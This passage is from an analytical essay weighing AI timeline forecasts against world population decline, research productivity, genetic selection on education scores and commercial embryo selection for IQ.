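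McCarthy objected to Kurzweil that human-level AI needs conceptual advances, which faster hardware can't supply. These results weaken that objection, because models now make such advances in at least one field, mathematics. The results are also relevant to the fear that a smaller population will have too few ideas, since the number of capable researchers in mathematics no longer depends only on the number of people.

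But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each success or failure. Testing a new idea in AI research may take weeks of experiments on expensive chips, and it may take years to find out whether a new line of research was worth starting. Companies could still make a lot of progress by automating the parts of AI research that they can check quickly. The proofs are strong evidence that AI will transform some sciences soon, but weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

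### What forecasters expect

The best-known early forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Scott Alexander's own argument about underpopulation depends on an early date. When the group published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Their group, the AI Futures Project, now mainly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately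 slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put less than a 4% chance on an effect that large by November. The group then estimated the date in several ways.

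| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in how well AI chooses experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's speed-up of software research per index point | July or December 2027 |
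| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely on data from the same few companies over a short period. The last method also starts from a model that had just failed. Keeping only its most aggressive runs corrects the model's settings, but if its structure is wrong, those runs may be no better than the others. If the overall speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, AI's share is only about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any errors would change their main conclusions.

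Other forecasters have also revised their predictions toward faster progress. According to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

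Surveys of researchers have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopted them. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year difference means the answers depend heavily on the wording. The survey is also three years old, and its date for the first question was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous survey, in 2022.

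### How reliable the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the project's scenario predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecast that moved in November was for a more demanding milestone than the automated coder.

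Forecasts have shifted by one to three years within a few months, so they are a poor basis for planning around a particular year. A forecast of 2027 could easily be wrong by five years, but that hardly matters for the comparison with population change. Vinge's 1993 range, which ends in 2030, may still be right.

More worryingly, the forecasters may share a mistake. Most of their evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so they could all be expecting AI to manage other tasks sooner than it will. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. If open-ended judgement improves much more slowly than coding, transformative AI could arrive decades later than forecast, and the benchmarks would show little sign of the delay.

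### How late AI would have to be

Current forecasts of very capable AI cluster around 2027 and 2028. The table shows how long after 2028 such AI would have to arrive for various demographic changes to come first.

| Demographic change | Date | Years after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Children born in 2026 reach the age of 25 | 2051 | 23 |
| World population peaks, by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate | About 2056 | 28 |
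| It falls 10% below that peak, if it immediately starts halving every 60 years | About 2065 | 37 |
| World population peaks, by the UN's projection | Mid-2080s | About 57 |

The table omits ageing because it has already begun to matter. Future births can affect the number of people who could build transformative AI only if it arrives after about 2050. A smaller world population probably could not hold it back before the second half of the 2060s.

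A delay that long would require a drastic slowdown. If the time horizon grew from 16 hours in mid-2026 to a working year only in 2051, it would double every three and a half years, six times as slowly as in METR's original trend. More plausibly, the horizon will keep growing while AI remains poor at work that nobody can score. Even then, AI would have about 25 years to improve at such work before the births of 2026 mattered. METR's ratings of evaluation design rose noticeably in one year.

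AI that can do most research therefore seems likely to exist before mid-century, and very likely before 2100. Transformative AI in the strict sense is less certain, because it also has to change the world. If the lag were as long as electricity's, machines that arrived in 2028 would not transform the economy until 2068. By then, on the lower population estimate, the world's population would have been shrinking for twelve years.

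## How fast population is changing and whether fewer people means fewer ideas

Estimates of when the world's population will peak range from about 2056 to the mid-2080s, and they have been getting earlier. In 2019, the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. Its 2022 projections put the peak at about 10.4 billion in 2086, and its 2024 projections put it at just under 10.3 billion in 2084, as Voronoi reports. The UN now sees an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

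The US Census Bureau expects a world population of about 10.23 billion in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026). That is 1.2 billion more than the peak Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect.

### The case for an early peak

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that this probably happened in 2023, give or take a year. The UN's central projection puts it about two decades from now, IntelliNews reports. The two sides hardly disagree about current fertility. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* gives a world fertility rate of about 2.25 children per woman in 2023, close enough to the global replacement rate of about 2.2 that a small error in counting births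 could put the world above or below replacement.

They disagree much more about the future. Fernández-Villaverde also told Thompson that his forecast matches the UN's low-fertility scenario, and that he and the UN were arguing about "the second decimal". But in that scenario women have, on average, half a child fewer than in the UN's main projection. The 2022 version had the world's population peaking at 8.9 billion in 2053, according to Capital Group's *How population decline could upend the global economy*.

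The best evidence for the lower path is that recent UN projections have been too high. In 37 countries with recent data, births were about 1.65 million, or 9.3%, below the UN's projections. In South Korea, UN demographers expected 350,000 births in 2023, but there were 230,000. However, the 37 countries together had only about 16 million births, a little over a tenth of the world total. Much of the remaining population growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa, and Fernández-Villaverde acknowledges that the data there are poor.

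He and Norrick also fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. The model splits each country's fertility into a component that all countries share and a trend specific to that country. The shared component peaked in 1978. Of the country-specific trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution. The declines must level off eventually, because fertility can't fall below zero. But as with von Foerster's equation, a good fit to the past can't show when that will happen.

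None of the usual explanations accounts for the decline in fertility, because it has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life as a whole makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They add that because children come in whole numbers, a small change is enough to lower a generation's fertility from 1.8 to 1.3. This understates the change, because half of women would have to have one fewer child.

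They expect little recovery. In concluding remarks that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they guess that long-run fertility will be about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies holding at 1.8. They add that AI could change all of this. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) finds that countries whose birth rates began to fall later have gone through the transition substantially faster. If Africa follows that pattern, the peak will probably come before the UN's date. A peak in the 2050s seems possible but far from certain.

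### Why the population keeps growing for decades

The world still adds about 69 million people a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population*, even if fertility is already below replacement. A simplified example shows how this momentum works. Suppose the world has 4 billion people under 30, 3 billion aged 30 to 59 and 1 billion aged 60 to 89, and everyone dies at 90. Suppose also that each generation from now on has 10% fewer children than it has members, a fertility rate of about 1.9.

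| Years from now | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
| 30 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 10.6 billion |
| 60 | 3.2 billion | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 10.8 billion |
| 90 | 2.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.6 billion | 9.8 billion |
| 120 | 2.6 billion | 2.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 8.8 billion |

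The number of young people falls from the start, but the total rises for 60 years because large generations grow old and replace much smaller ones in the older age groups. The totals are too high, since many people die before 90, but the order of events is realistic. Fernández-Villaverde says the number of children in the world has been falling since about 2012.

Population momentum also delays the effect of any recovery in births. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc 2026) describes a simulation in which every country with low fertility returns to replacement immediately and stays there. By 2100, the world would have only 17% more people than it otherwise would. In the United States, about three quarters of the people alive in 2050 will be over 24, so they have already been born. A 10% drop in births from now on would make the 2050 population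 only 2.5% smaller, and most of the missing people would be children.

The early effects of population change are a shortage of young workers and a growing number of old people. The Census Bureau expects the number of people over 65 to rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060. The UN projects that they will outnumber people under 18 by the late 2070s, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

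The large fall in population comes later. In *Long-term population projections* (Spears and Vyas, 2023), the population's eventual size depends on when fertility starts to recover. If fertility never recovers, the period with more than 2 billion people alive will last only about 400 years, and four fifths of all human births have already happened.

Some countries' populations will shrink much sooner than the world's. The UN figures below are from *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026).

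| Country or region | Fertility rate | Population in 2024 | Projection for 2100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | 345 million | 421 million | +22% |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 199 million | 185 million | –7% |
| China | 1.02 | 1,419 million | 639 million | –55% |
| South Korea | 0.72 | 52 million | 22 million | –57% |

American and western European women have almost the same number of children. The UN projects growth in the American population mainly because it assumes high immigration, which can't increase the population of the world as a whole.

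### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

A shrinking population would do less harm to science if each researcher kept contributing as much to growth as before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested whether that contribution has held steady. They measured research effort as spending on research divided by the wages of skilled workers, and defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by that effort.

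Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. To keep progress steady, the research workforce behind chips had to double about every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, steady growth over a century would require more than a hundred times as many researchers, rather than the tenfold increase Alexander assumed would be enough.

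Part of this decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. If a team adds the same amount to output every year, the growth rate falls as output rises, so the team seems to become less productive. That makes the title's claim about ideas debatable, but growth would still slow if the number of researchers merely stopped rising.

Jones's model of a shrinking population shows roughly how much a loss of researchers would slow the growth of knowledge. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 1% a year and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3. With a constant number of researchers, growth falls to half its initial rate after about 33 years. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1% a year, growth falls to 39% of its initial rate in that time. For the first few decades, then, the end of growth in the research workforce slows growth in knowledge more than the workforce's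 shrinking does.

The number of researchers can also keep rising while the population falls. Doubling the share of people who do research would make up for losing half the population. That share could probably rise, because many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to become scientists. It can't rise forever, but the increase could delay the effect of falling birth rates on research by decades.

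### What happened where birth rates fell

The evidence for Alexander's claim that scarce labour encourages automation comes from Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. For countries from 1950 to 2020, they related births per 100 people to later changes in output per working-age adult, allowing 20 years for the children to reach working age. They also studied wages, adjusted for changes in the age of the workforce, in 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets).

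The associations between lower birth rates and later economic outcomes are large. A birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher output per working-age adult in 2020, according to NBER's summary. In the American data, a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1940 was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. For comparison, the global birth rate fell by about two percentage points between 1950 and 2025, from 3.78% to 1.71%.

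There is a good case for using this measure here, although Smith objects that it leaves out retirees. In *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024) point out that growth in output per person can be misleading in an ageing country because the working-age population changes so much. Output per working-age person is also more relevant to the supply of ideas than output per person.

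Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant relationship between birth rates and total output, so places with fewer births seem to have produced about as much as other places while using fewer workers. They attribute this to labour-saving technology, which companies develop and buy when young workers are scarce. As evidence, they cite patents for such technology and a larger share of high-tech goods in exports. Companies also invested more in capital where birth rates fell, although standard growth models predict that a smaller workforce reduces investment. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for better education, more women in paid work and the decline of farming.

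Cause and effect could still run the other way, since people often have fewer children as a country develops. So the researchers also compared how many soldiers and civilians each country lost in the Second World War, because these losses reduced populations for reasons other than parents' choices. They found that the loss of young people, rather than population size itself, drove their results. War also destroys factories and changes governments, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of losing people, but it makes the labour-saving explanation more believable.

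### Why the world may differ from single countries

Comparisons between countries can miss a loss that all countries share. South Korea can benefit from machines and medicines invented in America even if no Korean does research. Suppose low birth rates everywhere cut the world's supply of new ideas by 20%, and every country uses the same ideas. Each country would then lose about the same amount of growth, so a comparison between them would not show the loss, though it would still show the advantage of the countries that automated more.

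The result of the war study is another reason for caution. If a shortage of young workers relative to older ones encourages automation, that incentive stops growing once the age structure settles. In the simplified population above, people under 30 fall from 50% of the total to 30% within 60 years. After that, their share stays the same but their number keeps falling by 10% every generation, so the pool of potential inventors would keep shrinking while companies' incentive to automate stayed constant.

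The study is good evidence that an ageing workforce doesn't have to make a country less productive, at least at the birth rates of the past 70 years. It is much weaker evidence about the world's total supply of ideas, because a country can get ideas and workers from abroad and the world as a whole cannot.

### How quickly machines could replace missing researchers

The supply of ideas depends less on births if machines can do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the number of such machines could grow. They start with the cost of running a model of a given quality. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, or roughly tenfold a year.

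The computing power available for running models was also growing by about 2.5 times a year, so AI companies could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, according to an estimate from Bloom and his co-authors that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times that 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore say that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's.

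The ratio is large partly because it compares percentages over a whole year. At 25-fold growth a year, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months, while human effort growing at 4% doubles about every 18 years. Measured by doubling times, AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. The conclusion still holds, because if AI and human researchers contributed equally today, AI would contribute about 24 times as much as humans a year later. By then it would hardly matter whether the number of human researchers had risen by 4% or fallen by 1%.

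On the same figures, AI could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If human research effort grew by 4% a year for the next century, it would total about 1,260 years of work at today's level. AI research effort that started equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year would reach that total in about two years and seven months. This assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work they do. If it raised useful work by only about 41%, because researchers duplicated one another's efforts, AI would take just under four years to make the same century of progress.

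MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect the fastest growth to last indefinitely. In their moderate scenario, the largest training runs can use about 10,000 times more computing power before reaching limits such as electricity supply. Algorithms become about 1,000 times more efficient, and computing power for running models grows 10,000-fold. Together, these multiply AI research effort by 100 billion over a decade, or about 12-fold a year. If AI also speeds up the improvement of its own software, they think research effort could grow about 40-fold a year.

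These estimates assume that companies keep devoting the same share of their computing power to research. They also assume that every gain in training efficiency can make models cheaper to run, and that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the last assumption reasonable but open to disagreement. The estimates leave out any benefit from making the models more intelligent, which could make AI effort grow faster than estimated.

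The weakest step is counting copies of a model as researchers. The 25-fold figure describes how many copies a company can run, and more copies don't help if none of them can do the work. In 2023, running 25 times as many copies of GPT-3.5 would have added almost nothing to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that AI will reach parity with human researchers, but we can't infer from the growth rate when that will happen. Extra copies probably help already in parts of mathematics, but not in fields where someone still has to choose the questions and judge the results.

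Once AI passes that point in a field, its starting level makes surprisingly little difference. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rate of 25-fold a year, AI that contributes a hundredth as much as human researchers would draw level in about 17 months, and AI that contributes a millionth as much would take about four years and four months. Even at a tenth of that rate, or 2.5-fold a year, AI would close the hundredfold gap in five years. So the main uncertainty is when machines can replace researchers, and population decline would take decades to offset the resulting growth in research.

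### What happens to a shrinking economy with AI

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye combine population change and automation in one economic model. It groups more than 150 countries into 17 regions. People in each region work, save and retire over lives of up to 100 years, and capital moves freely between regions. Each year, a region can adopt more automated methods of production, which pay off where labour is expensive compared with capital.

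World output in 2100 is 10% lower in the model when the only change is to replace the UN's 2017 population projections with those from 2024, which have 8.9% fewer people that year. Under the UN's low-fertility scenario, which Fernández-Villaverde considers realistic, output would be about a third lower. Output per worker grows almost equally fast with the 2017 and 2024 projections, so the loss comes mainly from having fewer workers.

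That last result can't show whether fewer people means fewer ideas, because productivity in the model grows along a separate path for each region, regardless of the number of researchers. If a smaller population produced fewer ideas, the loss of output would be larger than in the model.

The model is more informative about ageing. If benefits stay constant relative to average income, the average payroll tax needed for pensions rises from 13.1% of covered earnings in 2017 to 25.4% in 2100. In China, it reaches 38.1%. Most of the global increase also appears under the 2017 projections, which give 24.1%. Ageing is therefore a serious problem for public budgets even if the newest forecasts of population decline prove too pessimistic.

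To model AI, the researchers vary the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. In the United States, capital's share was 34% in 2017. By 2050 it rises to 37% if recent trends continue, 44% with faster automation and 60% in a scenario they call "transformative". They use that word much more narrowly than people who mean a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. In earlier work by Benzell and Ye, a similar shift raised American output in 2050 by 71% but left world output nearly unchanged, because investment moved to America from regions where cheap labour made automation less worthwhile.

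Automation also widens the gap between rich and poor regions in the model. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa falls from 5.9% of the American level in 2017 to 4.6% by 2100 if recent trends continue, or to 1.6% in the transformative scenario. A rich country might replace its missing workers with machines while a poorer one loses both workers and investment. These projections assume that America keeps its technological lead throughout the century. The model also leaves out machines that do research, which could lower the cost of automation everywhere.

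### Whether population decline could delay AI

Forecasts of AI that can do most research range from 2027 to about 2047. Children born from now on will be too young to affect research by then, but the fall in births so far could slow it. If births peaked around 2012, the number of people turning 25 will peak around 2037, a decade before the latest forecast.

Falling births would have only a small effect on the number of researchers by 2047. If births fell by 1% a year after 2012, about 10% fewer people would turn 25 in 2047 than in 2037. If researchers work from 25 to 65, only ten of the forty age groups in the workforce would be smaller than without the decline, by about 5% on average, so the whole workforce would be little more than 1% smaller. Even if AI researchers were all between 25 and 40, their number would be about 3 to 4% lower. If the rate of recruitment stayed constant, that might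 delay ten years of work by a few months.

AI companies can also recruit more people. Even a million AI researchers would be only one in 8,300 people worldwide. An employer that pays well can attract people from physics, finance or other software work, and it can hire from abroad if its own country is ageing. The AI workforce has been growing while birth rates have fallen. A 3% loss of potential recruits would matter little to a field still growing by even 5% a year.

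Progress may depend on a small number of exceptional people. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. A company can't just hire more of them when each generation contains fewer. But their number would also be only a few per cent lower by 2047, and better education in poor countries could find many who now never enter research.

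AI progress also depends on hardware. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year. Measured in doublings, more than half of this progress comes from using more computing power. Researchers still have to design better chips, which Bloom and his co-authors found increasingly difficult, but companies can also make more chips from existing designs.

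Ageing could affect investment in AI before it noticeably reduces the number of researchers. Governments that spend more on pensions may spend less on universities. But older populations hold more savings, and in Benzell and colleagues' baseline the return on capital falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100. Cheaper borrowing would make it easier to pay for data centres. A shortage of young workers would also make automation more profitable, as Acemoglu and colleagues found it did in the past. Until mid-century, population change could therefore speed AI up as easily as slow it down.

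Population decline is a more plausible obstacle if AI still can't do research by the 2060s or later, when Hanson's and Jones's calculations would start to matter for AI progress. Even then, recruiting a larger share of a smaller population could keep AI research growing for some time, because the field needs so few people.

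## How fast human biology can change

Human genes, and the number of people who carry each of them, change from one generation to the next. This happens unintentionally when people with some genes have more children than others, and deliberately when parents or doctors choose a child's genes. Unintentional change is very slow, and deliberate change could be much faster, but the children would still need time to grow up.

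### How natural selection shifts a trait

The change in a trait over one generation depends on how strong selection is and how heritable the trait is. To measure the strength, S, compare the average of a whole generation with the average of its parents, counting each parent once per child. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences between people that they pass on through their genes. The change in the next generation is

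R = h² × S.

Suppose the parents, counted this way, average one IQ point below their generation, and heritability is 0.5. If upbringing stays the same, their children will average half a point below that generation.

Researchers can also measure selection on genes with a polygenic score, which sums many small genetic effects to predict a trait. A child's score is on average midway between its parents' scores, so the score's heritability is effectively 1 and R equals S. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* applies this method to 33 scores in 409,629 British people, comparing each person's number of children with the average for their birth year. Several scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who volunteered for the study could explain this.

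### What researchers measured in Iceland

Alexander's figure for genetic decline comes from Iceland, which has an almost complete genealogy of its population. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge et al., 2017) calculated an education score for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 and counted their children. The score combines about 620,000 genetic markers, weighted by their association with schooling in 278,948 people outside Iceland. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer.

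The women had 2.84 children on average, and a child gets half its genes from its mother. The mothers' contribution to the change per generation is therefore

½ × (−0.084/2.84) ≈ −0.015 standard deviations.

Fathers contribute about −0.010. Dividing the total by the length of a generation gives a decline of 0.0087 standard deviations per decade. People with high scores also had children later, so they have fewer generations of descendants in the same time. Allowing for this increases the decline to 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

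Having children late is a disadvantage only while families are growing. In the formula Kong and colleagues derive, it becomes a small advantage once people have fewer than two children each, because a shrinking line of descendants shrinks more slowly when generations are longer. Low fertility would therefore remove one of the two causes of the decline.

The other cause may also have weakened. If one ignores children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the score is unrelated to family size. Such early births have become much rarer in rich countries.

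As a check, the researchers followed the average score directly in 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. It fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade, but people with high scores live longer, so the oldest people still alive to give samples had higher scores than their generation's average. Among people born since 1940, for whom this bias is smaller, the fall was 0.012. The researchers settled on 0.010 as a reasonable estimate for the whole period.

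### How 0.04 IQ points became 0.3

Among 1,577 Icelanders who took an IQ test, each additional standard deviation of the education score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. A fall in the score of 0.010 standard deviations per decade therefore corresponds to a loss of 0.038 IQ points per decade, or one point in about 260 years.

The often-quoted figure of 0.3 points is an extrapolation. The score explains only 3.74% of the differences in Icelanders' education. Kong and colleagues assume that all the relevant genes together explain 30%, and that the genes missing from the score affect family size and IQ in the same way as those in it. This gives

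0.038 × 30/3.74 ≈ 0.30 points per decade.

The factor of eight combines two steps. A complete score would fall about 2.8 times as fast, by 0.028 standard deviations per decade, and each standard deviation would be worth 2.8 times as many IQ points, 10.8 instead of 3.8. The researchers tested the first step with a weaker score that explained 2.52% of the differences in education, and it fell more slowly by exactly the expected ratio. That is a good check, but extrapolating from 3.74% to 30% is a much bigger jump than the one they tested. They also didn't test the IQ step. If a standard deviation were worth 10.8 points, the genes behind education would explain about half of the differences in IQ, which seems high when they explain only 30% of the differences in education.

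Family background could also inflate the estimate. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that the link between children's education scores and their school achievement at 16 fell by about a third after adjustment for their parents' scores. Part of the apparent effect of a child's own genes may come from the home the parents provide. The table shows the Icelandic figure reduced by the same third.

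| Estimate | Loss per decade | Loss from 2026 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score only | 0.038 points | 0.3 points |
| Scaled up to all genes, less a third | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Scaled up to all genes | 0.3 points | 2.2 points |

Even the largest estimate is small for an average person, and close to the 2.5 points Alexander accepts. The decline matters more at the top of the range. If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a fall of 2.2 points in the average reduces the share of people above 145 by about 39%. The measured effect alone reduces it by about 6%. The decline could therefore noticeably reduce the number of exceptional researchers by 2100, but only if the extrapolation is right and nothing else changes.

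IQ scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade, which is ten times the scaled-up genetic decline and in the opposite direction. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, was far too fast to be genetic, and most researchers credit changes in schooling, health and technology. Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries. In Norway, younger brothers have scored lower than older brothers from the same families, so the cause there is probably environmental too. The Flynn effect can no longer be relied on to hide a genetic decline, but its size shows that the environment can change scores much more than genetics can in a few decades.

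Iceland may not be typical either. Kong and colleagues stress that the direction and strength of selection depend on social conditions, and that the decline may be temporary. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* describes opposite relationships between education and family size for men and women, and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries. It also mentions a Wisconsin study in which genes for education reduced the number of children only among men, whereas in Iceland the effect was stronger among women.

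### Selection over the past ten thousand years

Ancient DNA covers a longer period than the Icelandic figures. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, they tested whether when a person lived helps predict how likely they were to carry it, after accounting for their relatedness to everyone else in the study. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant steadily more or less common.

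Even strong selection was slow compared with demographic change. A variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, and presumably protected people against some infection, rose from almost nothing to about 20% of the gene pool in 4,000 years.

Average scores that combine many genetic variants also rose over ten thousand years, by 0.74 standard deviations for performance on intelligence tests and 0.63 for years of schooling. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. At the Icelandic rate of 0.010 per decade, the schooling score would fall by 0.63 standard deviations in about 630 years. Recent selection in Iceland seems to be about 16 times as fast as the average over those ten thousand years, though the comparison is rough because the two studies built their scores differently.

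Migration can be mistaken for selection. If newcomers with different genes replace part of a population, many variants shift together without giving anyone an advantage. Earlier studies had identified 38 places outside one complicated region of the genome as sites of selection, but only 18 passed the new test. Akbari and colleagues attribute most of the failures to migration and mixing. To check the rise they found for schooling, they repeated the analysis with genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry is unrelated to migrations into Europe, and the rise remained. Within-family data, which also avoid the problem, gave weaker support.

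It is much less clear what selection was acting on. There are no intelligence test scores from the Bronze Age, and the variants associated with high scores today overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured a different metabolism and changed the test-score variants as a side effect. The researchers found no selection for brain volume. They also estimate that directional selection caused only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency, with the rest due to chance and other forces.

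### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body, take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. They then transfer the embryo with the best predicted result. Clinics have long used this method to avoid serious diseases caused by a single gene. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so selecting for it requires a polygenic score, which combines those effects.

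The expected gain is

gain = k × σ × r.

Here σ is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ among them. k is how far above the average the best embryo is expected to score, in standard deviations. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.75 for two hundred.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. In their simulation, summarized in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points. They used a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the spread that genes alone would produce among siblings if they explained half of all differences in IQ. The best of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5, so the estimate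 requires perfect knowledge of those genes.

Later estimates are mostly lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates a maximum gain of about 9 points, even if researchers knew the effect of every common variant, and finds that the best score available in 2016 would have given about 3. Many patients have only about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. Accounting for such losses reduced the expected gain to 0.4 and 0.7 points in two groups of real patients.

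Producing more embryos brings diminishing returns. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 6 IQ points, the best of a hundred 10.5, and the best of two hundred 11.5. A twentyfold increase in embryos less than doubles the gain, because each new embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

### What companies sell in 2026

Prospective parents can already pay for embryo selection based on polygenic scores. Live Science (2026) names four companies that sell it: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including intelligence.

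Nucleus's newest model, from September 2026, predicts a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the expected advantage over an average embryo is only about 7.2 points. This is the relevant number because parents who don't select would, on average, get an average embryo. The company tested the model on about 40,000 British siblings, and it explained about 19% of the cognitive differences. With the resulting r of about 0.44 and a σ of 10.7, the formula also gives 7.2 points, so the company's arithmetic is at least consistent.

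Testing genetic scores on siblings matters because parents choose among sibling embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly identified genes common in well-off families. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that a recent education score explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. The gain from selection is proportional to the square root of this percentage, so a company that used 15% instead of 5% would overstate the gain by about 70%. Merchant adds that the score explains almost nothing among people of colour.

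| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with perfect knowledge of the genes | 11.5 points |
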